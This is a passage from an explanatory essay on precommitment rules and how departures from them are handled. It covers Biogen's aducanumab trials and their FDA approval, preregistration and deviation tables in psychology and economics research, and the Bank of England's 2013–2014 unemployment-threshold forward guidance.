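On June 14, 2019, Biogen and FDA reviewers agreed that it would have been better not to declare futility. They then spent months working together to understand why the trials' results differed. On October 21 they agreed that the early halt had not made the results uninterpretable, and the next day Biogen announced its plan to seek approval. In *Aducanumab Heads to the FDA After Biogen Analysis Proves Positive*, Bigica (2019) called this a surprising reversal. Biogen added the new data cut-off to its statistical plan in November, after the FDA commented on it.

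On November 6, 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether Study 302, viewed on its own, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain (BioSpace, 2020). The FDA also asked whether Study 302 could serve as the primary evidence once they took everything else into account, and ten voted no and one was uncertain. Some members also objected that the FDA and Biogen had written the briefing document jointly, which made it hard to tell whose view they were reading, according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*.

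The FDA's staff disagreed about approval. The clinical reviewer found Study 302 exceptionally persuasive, and the clinical pharmacologists also recommended approval. The statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, recommended against it because the planned analyses gave one positive and one negative trial, and later exploratory analyses could not outweigh the negative one.

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab on different grounds. Its accelerated pathway allows approval based on a *surrogate*, a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, provided that the company later runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The surrogate was reduction in amyloid plaque, which was not the trials' registered primary outcome. Unlike most teams that switch outcomes, the FDA explained the change publicly. Dunn argued that across groups of patients, greater plaque reduction went with slower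 decline. The exception was the high-dose group in Study 301, where the drug cleared plaque but patients declined as fast as those on placebo. This is a problem for his argument because the large trials had only two high-dose groups.

Several of the agency's advisers resigned over the decision, and the European Medicines Agency recommended against approval. Biogen halved the drug's price of $56,000 a year, and in April 2022 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, limited coverage to patients in randomized trials. In January 2024 Biogen said it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial early, though that trial might have settled whether the drug worked. The company attributed this to a change of priorities rather than to concerns about safety or effectiveness.

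### A faulty rule or a reopened question?

There is a strong case that the futility rule gave the wrong result. Combining the trials made sense only if the drug had a similar effect in both. Otherwise, a failing trial could pull a promising one below the cut-off. An invented example pairs the trial described earlier, which was 1.25 standard errors ahead at halfway, with an equally large one that shows no effect. The first has a 39% chance of success on its own trend, but only 18% on the combined trend. The second has about a 2% chance on the combined trend, so Biogen's rule would stop both.

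The dose had also changed. About two-thirds of the patients carried a gene variant that raises the risk of brain swelling on the drug, so Biogen at first limited their high dose to 6 mg per kilogram. In 2017, after reassuring data from a smaller study, it raised this to 10 mg. The patients who had finished by December 2018 had joined earliest, so they were more likely to have received the lower dose. If more of the drug works better, their results were a poor guide to later patients' results. Emerson would have discarded the futility analysis after this change. Biogen had time to do so, since it finalized the statistical plan about eighteen months after raising the dose.

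The analysis also left out everyone who had not yet had time to complete 78 weeks, a restriction that was not in the plan. According to Emerson, 15–20% more statistical information was available by March, and Biogen should have examined it before accepting the committee's advice. He also found two versions of the criterion in circulation. One was met if each trial had less than a 20% chance of success, and the other if there was less than a 20% chance that both would succeed. When one trial is going well and the other badly, the second version can call for stopping even though the first does not.

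Emerson, who sat on the advisory committee, is nonetheless among the drug's sharpest critics. He and Massie object that Biogen and the FDA, faced with two conflicting results, treated Study 302 as the real finding and Study 301 as the one that needed explaining. If a drug is useless, the chance that at least one of two trials would reach a p-value of 0.012 by luck is 1 − 0.988², or about 2.4%. Emerson says the FDA has historically looked for a value below 1%, plus strong supporting evidence, before relying on a single trial.

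The explanations for Study 301 came after the results. One was that its high-dose group included, by chance, more patients who were declining rapidly, and another was that fewer patients had received the full 10 mg dose. Dunn's memo calls these analyses exploratory and acknowledges that they did not remove the uncertainty. The dose explanation is also hard to reconcile with Study 301's own results, in which patients on the low dose did slightly better than those on the high dose. In its *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen’s BLA for Aducanumab* (2020), the campaign group Public Citizen argued that an objective review did not support the FDA's enthusiasm and criticized the agency's close collaboration with Biogen. According to a staff report from the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees (2022), the FDA's internal review judged the contacts before the advisory meeting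 appropriate but made three findings about atypical aspects of them.

Both criticisms are sound. Biogen probably should not have stopped the trials, and the faults in its rule were visible before anyone saw the results. A futility stop also doesn't rule out a later analysis, and Emerson accepts that the planned analysis of the final data was still valid. But in that analysis, one trial succeeded and the other failed. A mistaken halt was a good reason to run another trial, but not to count the success and explain away the failure. Emerson suggested giving the drug to everyone at first, then randomly withdrawing it from some of the patients who tolerated it to see whether they declined faster.

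### What the plan could have settled

Biogen could have written into its 2018 plan that a change of dose would cancel the futility analysis, or that the committee must project each trial's outcome separately if the trials' results differed by more than a stated amount. Under either clause, anyone could have shown in March 2019 that the halt was an error, and resuming the trials would have meant following the plan. The plan could also have required a check of newly arrived data before a final decision to stop.

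It also needed a clause about split results. If Biogen had said that both trials must succeed, or that a split would lead to a third trial, then relying on Study 302 alone would have clearly breached that commitment. Instead, the company and the FDA worked out what a split meant after they knew which trial had succeeded. The permission to consider "other data" could not fill this gap, because it was broad enough to justify either stopping or continuing.

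## Preregistration in psychology and how deviations are reported

Biogen's plan had no clause for a split result. Psychologists often find similar gaps in their plans, usually with far less at stake, and some have written rules for departing from a plan and reporting that they did so.

### Why psychologists began to preregister

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments in a leading journal that seemed to show people sensing future events. Critics attributed the results to practices such as trying several analyses, selecting data and writing the hypothesis after the analysis. But many mainstream studies used similar methods, so the same criticism could be made of much of psychology, according to *Study preregistration*. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated 100 published studies. Of the originals, 97 had reported significant results, but only 36 of the repeats did.

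Psychologists borrowed preregistration from medicine. From 2015, the journal *Psychological Science* printed a badge on papers whose authors had posted a dated study plan in a public repository. Authors could disclose deviations from the plan in their badge application, but nobody at the journal reviewed the plan.

### Registered Reports

A *Registered Report* goes further, because the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes two stages of review. Researchers first submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can ask for changes, and once the plan satisfies them, the journal gives "in principle acceptance", a commitment to publish whatever the researchers find. The researchers then carry out the study and submit the finished paper, and reviewers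 check only whether they followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Reviewers may not reopen debate about the methods, and the editor may not reject the paper because the results are dull.

With an ordinary time-stamped plan, a positive result still improves the odds of publication, so authors have an incentive to depart from the plan to get one. Under a Registered Report, the journal accepts the paper before the results are known, and authors can lose that acceptance by departing from the plan. According to the guide *Practical routes to preregistration*, later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval, and over 300 journals offer the format.

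*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared all 71 Registered Reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The data supported each paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Some of this gap may come from who uses Registered Reports and what they use them for. Many early Registered Reports repeated older studies, often because the original findings were in doubt. But when the preprint of *An excess of positive results* excluded direct replications, the share of positive results in Registered Reports rose only to 50%. Chambers and Tzavella add that researchers who are guaranteed publication may test riskier ideas, and that the format may attract researchers who were already careful. Scheel and colleagues did not directly test whether the format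 reduces bias, so their comparison can't separate these explanations.

The 96% success rate in ordinary papers is hard to believe, though. Even if every hypothesis was true and every study had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, which is better than most psychology studies manage, only about 90% of the papers would report success. A higher figure means that failures went unpublished, that authors adjusted their hypotheses or analyses, or that the count was generous. Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as support, which made their count somewhat generous.

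### How closely authors follow their plans

Most preregistered studies are not Registered Reports, and their authors deal with deviations largely on their own. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked every article published with a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles had 38 plans, but the team could not use 11 of them, either because it was unclear which document was the final version or because the plan lacked basic details such as a sample size or a statistical model.

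Two raters compared each of the other 27 plans with the published study on six points, then sent their findings to the authors and corrected 14 of the 162 judgements in response. Two studies had followed their plans throughout. One had deviated and disclosed everything. The remaining 24 had at least one deviation that the authors had not fully disclosed. Three parts of the plan caused most of the trouble:

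| Part of the plan | No deviation found | Deviation fully disclosed | Deviation not fully disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Rules for excluding participants | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Many of these deviations were harmless. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra child by mistake and said so. Some authors removed duplicate internet addresses from an online survey without mentioning it in both documents, because they considered this routine. Others deviated at a reviewer's suggestion. Like COMPare's count of switched outcomes, the tally counts small and large changes equally, and Claesen and colleagues do not claim that anyone deliberately hid a deviation. But a dropped exclusion rule can change a result, and a reader who trusts the badge cannot tell which kind of deviation a paper contains.

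The count of deviations also favours vague plans. The raters recorded no deviation when the paper was merely compatible with the plan, so a team that registered "a regression model" had fewer recorded deviations than a team that named its variables and then changed one.

These were early papers, and practice seems to have improved since. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies from 2017 to 2020, which found undisclosed deviations in 65% of them and reported that plans became more specific over time. But a later and broader assessment, *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), found inconsistencies in much the same areas: data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria.

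If authors follow their plans this loosely, preregistration may do little to stop them from finding what they hoped to find. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding Registered Reports, with unregistered studies matched by year and by similarity of cited literature. On average, 69% of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, against 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could have been due to chance.

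The preregistered studies also had larger samples, with a median of 216 people rather than 116, and researchers had calculated the sample size they needed for 55% of them, compared with 23% of the unregistered studies. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size made no difference. van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every result in the unregistered papers, not just the main one, which probably explains why they found 68% of results were positive while Scheel and colleagues found 96%. An earlier study by Schäfer and Schwarz, which looked at each paper's key result and included some Registered Reports, did find a difference, with positive results in 64% of preregistered papers and 79% of unregistered ones.

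I think much of the effect in Registered Reports comes from the journal's commitment and the second review.

### Registration without a plan

Economics allows a comparison between preregistration with and without a detailed plan. The American Economic Association's registry requires only a bare outline of a trial, and about half of researchers choose to attach a detailed *pre-analysis plan*. For *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles reporting randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of those had a plan.

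The main test looks at results close to the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors. If nobody is nudging or selecting results, roughly as many should fall just below the line as just above it. A surplus just above suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until they crossed it, or that journals rejected the near misses. Preregistered trials had almost the same surplus as unregistered ones. Among the preregistered trials, however, the share of these borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower when there was a plan. Journals' apparent preference for significant results followed the same pattern:

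| Trials | How many times likelier a significant result was to appear in print |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 1.65 |
| Preregistered, no analysis plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered, with an analysis plan | 1.38 |

This evidence for plans is weaker than it looks. Trials with a plan did better than registered trials without one, but on the borderline test they did not do significantly better than unregistered trials. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that different kinds of researchers choose each route. The advantage also disappeared at the looser 10% significance level. "Preregistered" here means registered before the trial ended, and only 29 of the 83 trials were registered before they began. The team had not planned to compare trials with and without plans, and it labels that comparison exploratory.

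About a third of the results in the preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration had not mentioned. Some registrations were vague, listing "health outcomes" rather than, say, "incidence of cardiac arrest". Published outcomes matched the registration in 74% of cases when it was vague and 68% when it was specific. Vague commitments are easier to meet, as the assessors of AI developers' frameworks also found. Economics journals also had no norm that authors must declare departures, so readers learned very little from seeing a registration number.

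### How a change affects the test

Unforeseen events, mistakes in the plan, missing information and assumptions that turn out not to hold can all be reasons to deviate from a preregistration. A rule that treated every deviation as misconduct would force researchers to run analyses they know to be wrong. In *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024), the psychologist Daniel Lakens offers a better standard, which judges a deviation by its effect on the *severity* of the test and the validity of the conclusion. A test is severe if it would probably have gone against the claim had the claim been false.

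Suppose a team predicts that a drug will improve memory and registers a two-sided test, which allows for effects in either direction. If the drug does nothing, the test statistic will still land above +1.96, and falsely support the prediction, 2.5% of the time. The team gets +1.8, switches to a one-sided test with a cut-off of 1.645, and announces success. A useless drug would exceed that cut-off 5% of the time, so the switch doubles the risk of falsely supporting the prediction. If the team had registered the one-sided test from the start, the risk would still have been 5%, but readers would have known about it.

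Other changes make a test more trustworthy. For example, a study might have 20 people in one group and 80 in the other, and plan an analysis that assumes scores vary equally in both. If the standard deviation is actually twice as large in the smaller group, a test designed to produce false positives 5% of the time will produce them about 18% of the time. Welch's test, which doesn't assume equal variation, keeps the rate close to 5%. Using the planned test would follow the preregistration but mislead readers about the risk of a false positive.

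Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, objects that permitting changes to preregistered tests undermines the argument for preregistration. A procedure's error rate depends on what the researchers would have done with other data as well as on what they did with the data they have. If they change tests whenever a sample seems to call for it, nobody can list all the changes they might have made, so the rate can't be calculated. This point about the exact rate is fair, but readers can still use the plan to rerun the original analysis and see how much the result depends on the change.

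Researchers can also write possible deviations into the plan in advance. For example, a plan might include the rule "if one group's standard deviation is more than 1.5 times the other's, use Welch's test." Switching tests is then part of the plan, and anyone can simulate its error rate. Such a rule works like an escape clause and likewise covers only the problems somebody thought of.

*Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) supports Lakens's view that preregistration needs a justification from the philosophy of science, and that letting others judge the severity of a test provides one.

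### The deviation table

To judge severity, readers need information that most papers scatter or omit. Willroth and Atherton (2024) had reported their own deviations in footnotes, separate online lists and remarks in the text. They propose a single table instead, with a row for each deviation. The table records the type of change, the reason, the timing, the original wording, what the researchers did instead and how the change might affect a reader's interpretation. Timing has five options, from before data collection to after the results of the planned analysis are known.

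van den Akker and colleagues disclosed two deviations of their own in the text of *Preregistration in practice*. In Willroth and Atherton's format, they would look roughly like this:

| Field | First deviation | Second deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Analysis | Sample size |
| Original plan | Include hypotheses that predicted no effect | Use 210 preregistered studies |
| What the team did | Left those hypotheses out | Used 193 |
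| Reason | Oversight: the method for unregistered papers assumed that every hypothesis predicted an effect | Mostly that some journals were missing from the database used to find matching papers |
| Timing | Unclear: the team realized the problem "in hindsight" | After preregistration, while collecting data |
| Had the team seen the results? | Not stated | Apparently not |
| Effect on the result | None: p = 0.96 with the change, 0.98 without | Small: the main test still had ample power to detect the expected difference |

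This is good disclosure by the standards of the field. The team gave its reasons and reported the planned analysis next to the new one. Filling in the table still exposes a gap, because the team did not report whether it had seen the result before dropping the hypotheses. This hardly matters here, since both analyses give the same answer. If the change had moved the p-value from 0.06 to 0.04, a sceptical reader would have wanted to know this first.

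The template has a separate section for *unregistered steps*, which are choices the researchers had to make because the plan did not cover them. Willroth and Atherton give an example from a study of personality in rural and urban areas. The plan sorted places into three levels of rurality but did not specify whether to analyse these as points on a scale or as separate categories. One author analysed them as points on a scale before the team realized that it had meant to use separate categories. The team reported both analyses, and the findings agreed.

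Their advice on when to deviate is fairly strict. A change is probably justified if the study cannot go ahead without it, or if it clearly improves the research. If the only reason is something like a reviewer's preference for another method, authors should run the planned analysis and add the alternative beside it. Once they know the results, they should leave the registration unchanged and report the change in the paper. This rule would exclude the edits some trial teams made to their registry entries after publication.

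Authors may worry that a full table will count against them. Willroth and Atherton asked psychology editors how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The average was 3.3 if the authors had disclosed and explained the deviation and 1.3 if reviewers had discovered it. The results include only 34 of the 170 editors approached, and those may be the ones who care most about the subject. Authors may still prefer not to disclose a deviation if they expect nobody to look for it. The editors said they personally checked papers against their plans about 65% of the time, and 9% said their journal told reviewers to look for deviations.

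### A retraction over preregistration

In November 2023, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had each discovered new effects, 16 in all, and then tried to replicate their own and one another's. They used large samples, preregistration and openly shared methods, and 86% of the replications succeeded. The paper attributed the high rate to these practices. Before the journal published it, *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* had already cited the 86% as a sign that such practices can drastically increase replication.

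The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer had pointed out that the paper described its analyses as preregistered when those behind its main claim were not. The laboratories had preregistered their individual experiments, but the project as a whole had set out to study something else, the *decline effect*, in which findings seem to shrink with each repetition. After further review, the editors no longer had confidence in the findings. They concluded that the authors had misstated what the project was designed to test, had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had reported their data and analyses incompletely.

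The authors agreed to the retraction because the statements about preregistration were wrong, but they disputed the other concerns. The journal invited them to submit a new version. One of the authors was Brian Nosek, the lead author of *The Preregistration Revolution*, so inexperience with preregistration does little to explain the errors.

The 86% replication rate that Protzko and colleagues reported may well be accurate, but the design would have struggled to show what produced it, because there was no comparison group of laboratories working without these practices. The team had set out to study declining effects, found that its effects held up, and wrote about that instead. This was an interesting discovery in data the team already had, and presenting it that way would have weakened the paper's claim but avoided the most damaging objection. For the 24 studies in which Claesen and colleagues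 found undisclosed deviations, the usual consequence was an email asking the authors to comment. The journal retracted the Protzko paper after outsiders compared its claims with the project's records.

### Weak theories

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues argued in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that a study can follow its registered plan perfectly and still test an idea that was not worth testing. They argued that psychology's problem is theories so loose that they fit almost any result, and that writing down a prediction in advance does not make those theories more precise. For example, a team might start from the theory that stress "affects" memory and register a prediction that stressed people will remember less. If they remember more, the prediction fails but the theory survives, because an improvement is also an effect. Anyone can work out what a precise theory predicts, whether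 or not somebody registered the prediction first.

*Psychology needs to get tired of winning* makes a milder version of the complaint. It accepts that preregistration and open data are necessary but doubts that they are enough, since a field could replicate all its findings and still have only unconnected facts.

Defenders of preregistration largely concede this. In 2021, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn replied to similar criticism by comparing preregistration to random assignment, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science but which few people would give up for that reason. The same conclusion follows from viewing preregistration in terms of severity, since a plan helps readers judge how severely a study tested a particular prediction, but not whether that prediction follows from any theory.

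I think the critics are right about theory but claim too much when they treat precise theory as a substitute for preregistration. A theory can predict the direction and size of an effect without specifying how many people to test, whom to exclude or how to handle missing answers. These are the decisions that researchers in Claesen and colleagues' sample most often changed without saying so.

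## The Bank of England's 7% unemployment threshold, 2013 to 2014

Anyone who read a newspaper could check whether the Bank of England was following its guidance, whereas readers rarely check whether a psychology study followed its plan. In August 2013 the Bank said it did not intend to raise interest rates at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. It saw an even chance that this would take more than three years, but it took about six months. The Bank never broke the rule, but within a year a member of Parliament compared it to an unreliable boyfriend.

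### Guidance when rates cannot fall

The Bank cut Bank Rate, its main interest rate, from 5% in the summer of 2008 to 0.5% in early 2009. It saw little to gain from going lower, because people can hold cash, which pays no interest, and because very low rates might weaken the banks. It bought £375 billion of government bonds instead, but in mid-2013 the economy was still more than 3% smaller than before the financial crisis.

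The Bank could also influence borrowing through expectations about future interest rates. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), about 80% of new mortgages had fixed rates, and a lender who fixes a rate for several years has to guess where Bank Rate will go. If lenders expect it to stay low, borrowing gets cheaper today. The Bank worried that the first good economic news would lead markets to expect a rise too early, which would raise borrowing costs and stifle the recovery. In June 2013 UK markets had already reacted sharply to news about American interest rates.

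*The Forward Guidance Paradox*, by the Bank economists Haberis, Harrison and Waldron, uses a textbook model to show why people may not believe an Odyssean promise to keep rates low. In their simulation, a deep recession holds rates at zero for seven quarters, and the central bank promises to keep them there for longer. If everyone believes the promise, four extra quarters help much more than three. But the longer promise also leads to more inflation later, which makes the central bank more tempted to break it. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. Once people allow for that temptation, the fourth quarter adds almost nothing. Haberis and colleagues thought that central banks had mostly explained how they make decisions, without making promises of this kind.

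### The August 2013 rule

The Bank considered three kinds of guidance. Vague wording such as "for an extended period" would have told people little they didn't already know. A date would have been simple, but the Bank would have had to move it whenever the economy changed, and people might then think it had broken a promise. The US Federal Reserve had moved its own date from mid-2013 to late 2014 and then to mid-2015 within thirteen months. The Bank chose an economic condition so that people could revise their expectations themselves as the data came in.

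| Part of the rule | The Bank's version |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The headline unemployment rate, a three-month average from the official Labour Force Survey |
| Level | 7% |
| Judge | Official statisticians for the rate itself; the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee for what to do about it |
| Action | No rise in Bank Rate and no reduction in bond holdings before 7%; at 7%, a fresh assessment |
| Escape clause | Three "knockouts", any of which would cancel the rule |
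| Review date | None, though the committee met every month |
| Duty to disclose deviations | None specific, though the committee published minutes of its meetings |

The first knockout applied if the committee thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be at least 2.5%, half a point above its target. The second applied if the public's medium-term inflation expectations were no longer "sufficiently well anchored". The third applied if low rates threatened financial stability in a way that regulators could not contain with their other powers. If any knockout was breached, the guidance would end, but the committee would not be obliged to raise rates.

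These clauses differed in how well they protected against the committee's own mistakes. The committee judged the first using its own inflation forecast, and the Bank of England acknowledged that if it misjudged how much room the economy had to grow, that forecast would probably be wrong too. The second relied on outside evidence, such as surveys and market prices, but set no numerical threshold. Only the third was judged by a separate body, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which would have to announce its finding publicly.

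The Bank insisted that 7% was a threshold and not a trigger, because it thought no single measure of the economy was enough to decide policy. It accepted that a threshold might affect expectations less than a trigger would, because people would be less certain about what would happen once it was reached.

### Why unemployment, and why 7%

The Bank wanted to keep supporting the economy until most of the *slack* (idle workers and unused capacity in firms) had gone. Nobody can observe slack directly. The Bank rejected the *output gap*, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce, because estimates were very uncertain and would be hard for the public to understand.

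Economic growth is a familiar measure, but statisticians often revise their estimates of it. Since 1993, first estimates had shown annual growth rising above 3% four times, and revisions had removed two of these rises within six months. The most recent data showed five such rises, none of which had appeared in the first estimates. A rule tied to growth could therefore have taken effect because of a rise that revisions later removed.

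Unemployment figures come out monthly, are revised little and make sense to most people. The Bank's staff put the equilibrium rate, the level below which wages would start to push up inflation, at about 6.5%. The committee wanted to start withdrawing support before unemployment fell that far, so it chose 7%, between 6.5% and the 7.8% rate at the time.

The Bank knew that the unemployment rate could be misleading. It falls when people find jobs, but also when they give up looking. The equilibrium rate might be higher or lower than 6.5%. The published figure had a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, so when it was 7.0%, the true rate could be anywhere from 6.7% to 7.3%. The Bank added that unemployment could probably fall well below 7% over time.

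### Three years in six months

In the Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013), the committee thought unemployment was as likely to reach 7% before the third quarter of 2016 as after it. By November, the estimated chance of reaching 7% by the end of 2014 had risen from 23% to 50%, assuming unchanged interest rates in both forecasts, as the investment commentator Ward (2013) noted in *UK Inflation Report*. If rates instead rose as markets expected, the chance was about 40%, according to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report November 2013* (2013).

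| Forecast | Latest unemployment rate | When the Bank expected 7% |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 7.8% | Even chance by the third quarter of 2016 |
| November 2013 | 7.6% | Even chance by the end of 2014, if rates stayed at 0.5% |
| February 2014 | 7.1% | By spring 2014 |

Unemployment fell below 7% in February 2014. Outside forecasters had not obviously predicted this better than the Bank. In *The Bank of England's inflation report*, the economist Milas responded to the revised forecast by arguing that unemployment might still not reach 7% until the second quarter of 2016.

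The Bank's main error was to expect productivity to recover with demand, which it barely did. If output grows by 3% in a year and each worker produces 2% more, firms need only about 1% more workers, but they need 3% more if productivity does not grow. In a country with about 30 million people in work, the difference is roughly 600,000 jobs. If the workforce stays the same size, that is nearly two percentage points of unemployment, more than twice the gap between 7.8% and 7%. Almost half a million more people found work in the six months after the announcement.

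### Replacing the rule

On February 12, 2014, with unemployment at 7.1%, the committee published guidance for the period after unemployment reached the threshold. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) estimated that the economy still had slack worth 1% to 1.5% of national output. About half of this came from unemployment above its equilibrium rate, and most of the rest from people who wanted to work longer hours. The committee aimed to use up the slack over two to three years. It expected to raise rates only gradually, to a level well below the 5% that had been normal before the crisis.

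The staff had also lowered their estimate of the equilibrium unemployment rate to between 6% and 6.5%, because long-term unemployment had fallen unusually fast. This put the 7% threshold between half a point and a full point above the estimated equilibrium, compared with half a point in August, so reaching it was a weaker reason to raise interest rates.

The Bank had reasonable grounds for revising its estimate, even though the timing looked suspiciously convenient. Inflation had fallen faster than expected, from 2.9% in June 2013 to 2.0% in December, and wages were growing slowly. Neither suggests an economy running out of workers. The Bank had also said from the start that it might leave interest rates unchanged when unemployment reached 7%.

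The new guidance was much harder to check, though. In August the committee had rejected the output gap because nobody could observe it, but six months later it tied its guidance to spare capacity, which is much the same thing. A newspaper reader could no longer tell how close the condition was to being met. Buckley described the change in *Carney's forward guidance replaced by traditional policymaking* as a return to weighing all the economic news as it arrived. Johnstone (2014) reported in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance* that some analysts called the policy confusing.

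### The unreliable boyfriend

On June 12, 2014, the Bank's governor, Mark Carney, told financiers at Mansion House that the first interest rate rise could come sooner than markets expected. Less than two weeks later, he emphasized weak wages and remaining spare capacity in the economy to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which suggested a later rise. Pat McFadden, a Labour member of the committee, compared the Bank to a boyfriend who blows hot and cold.

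In his 2022 speech *Reliable partners*, Broadbent, who sat on the rate-setting committee throughout this period, presents McFadden's remark as an illustration of how the 7% rule was misunderstood. Many observers did treat the threshold as a trigger and were confused when rates did not rise, and Broadbent concedes that the rule's "if not p then not q" logic may have been too convoluted. Two days after the February 2014 report, the BBC was describing forward guidance as a promise. But McFadden made the remark after the governor had given two conflicting hints, which had little to do with whether people understood the rule's logic.

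In July 2015 Carney hinted again at a rise, saying the decision would probably come into sharper relief "around the turn of the year". He added that shocks could change the timing, and they did, but people criticized him for misleading them when no rise came. In August 2016, after the vote to leave the European Union, the Bank cut Bank Rate to 0.25%. The first rise came on November 2, 2017, when unemployment was about 4.3%, and only returned the rate to 0.5%. The rate did not go above 0.5% until August 2018, five years after the Bank announced the 7% threshold.

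### The Federal Reserve's 6.5%

The Federal Reserve had adopted a similar rule in December 2012. It expected to keep rates exceptionally low at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, its forecast of inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%, and longer-term inflation expectations remained well anchored. Like the Bank of England's 7%, the 6.5% figure was a threshold rather than a trigger, and US unemployment also fell faster than expected. The Fed had described the rule as consistent with its earlier guidance of low rates until at least mid-2015, but unemployment was already down to 6.7% by early 2014.

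In December 2013 the Federal Reserve said it would probably keep rates low well after unemployment fell below 6.5%. In March 2014 it dropped the 6.5% threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial conditions. It said the change did not alter its policy intentions. It did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%.

Market rates jumped during this exit when the new chair, Janet Yellen, suggested at the March press conference that rates might rise around six months after the Federal Reserve stopped buying bonds. But the Federal Reserve probably lost less credibility than the Bank did, because its rule had lasted fifteen months rather than six and it had played down the 6.5% figure before abandoning it. It was also reducing its monthly bond purchases in visible steps, from $85 billion to $75 billion and then $65 billion,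 so people had something other than unemployment to watch. The British threshold was the first major policy of a new governor, who had presented it as a source of clarity, and the forecast behind it failed much more quickly.

### Did the guidance change expectations?

The Bank had hoped to stop market interest rates from rising too early, but they were higher in November 2013 than before the announcement. Strong economic data explain part of the rise. Some traders had also expected looser guidance, with a threshold below 7% and less emphasis on the risks of inflation and financial instability. But traders told the Bank that market rates would have been higher still without the guidance. Short-term rates rose again after the February guidance, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2014).

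Economists' forecasts offer better evidence that professionals understood the rule. The Bank of England's *Minutes November 2013* (2013) record that most economists in a Reuters poll that autumn expected the first rate rise within two quarters of unemployment reaching 7%. By late January, they had brought forward their forecast of when unemployment would reach 7% by about 18 months, to the first quarter of 2014. They had brought forward their forecast of the first rate rise by only six months, to the second quarter of 2015, so they now expected a gap of more than a year between the two.

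The Bank of England also published surveys of companies and households:

| | Companies surveyed by Markit | Companies surveyed by the Bank's regional staff | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of responses | 231 | 1,574 | 973 |
| Picked out the guidance from a list | About 75% | 90% | About 20% |
| Now expected rates to stay low for longer | 45% | 47% | 23% |
| Now expected an earlier rise | 14% | 19% | 13% |
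| Felt more confident | 58% | 74% | 15% |

These figures suggest that the guidance reached businesses much better than the public. Slightly more households felt less confident than felt more confident, and 79% said the guidance would not change what they did. The company results probably overstate the guidance's effect, because answering was voluntary and people are not very good at judging what they would have believed without an announcement. In addition, the Markit question was about the Bank's "recent policies and communications" in general, which might have included its support for bank lending.

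Research on other countries compares kinds of guidance, mostly by measuring how market rates respond. The Bank of England's 2013 review of this work cites Swanson and Williams, who found that yields on US government debt lasting a year or more became much less sensitive to economic news only from late 2011. The Federal Reserve replaced vague wording with a date at about that time, but it was also buying bonds, which could have had the same effect. A date doesn't always convince markets. In 2009 the Bank of Canada said it would hold its rate at 0.25% for at least a year if inflation behaved as expected, but market rates for ten to twelve months ahead stayed above that. Another study found that Canada's date had no more lasting effect than the vaguer American wording of the time.

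Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019), in *Can More Public Information Raise Uncertainty?*, made a broader comparison that included guidance tied to economic conditions. They found that bond yields responded less to economic news when guidance was tied to economic conditions or a distant date, and more when it was tied to a near date. Their explanation is that investors who rely on a central bank's statement put less of their own information into market prices, so everyone learns less from those prices. A weak statement may not contain enough information to make up for what is lost. This supports the Bank's choice of a condition over a date, at least as a way to calm markets.

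Calmer markets are not always better, however. Broadbent worries that investors who wait for the central bank's guidance may stop thinking about the economy for themselves, though he calls this a conjecture. Guidance may also have lost some of its influence. In *Living Up to Expectations*, Cole, Martinez-Garcia and Sims (2023) estimated what share of people take guidance into account when they form expectations. The share was around one half in the United States, Britain and Germany, and it fell over time in every country they studied. It also fell in countries that had never used an unemployment threshold, so the 7% rule can't be the main cause. These estimates depend on a particular economic model, in which people who ignore guidance count as evidence of low credibility even if they have never heard of it.

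### Did the rule do its job?

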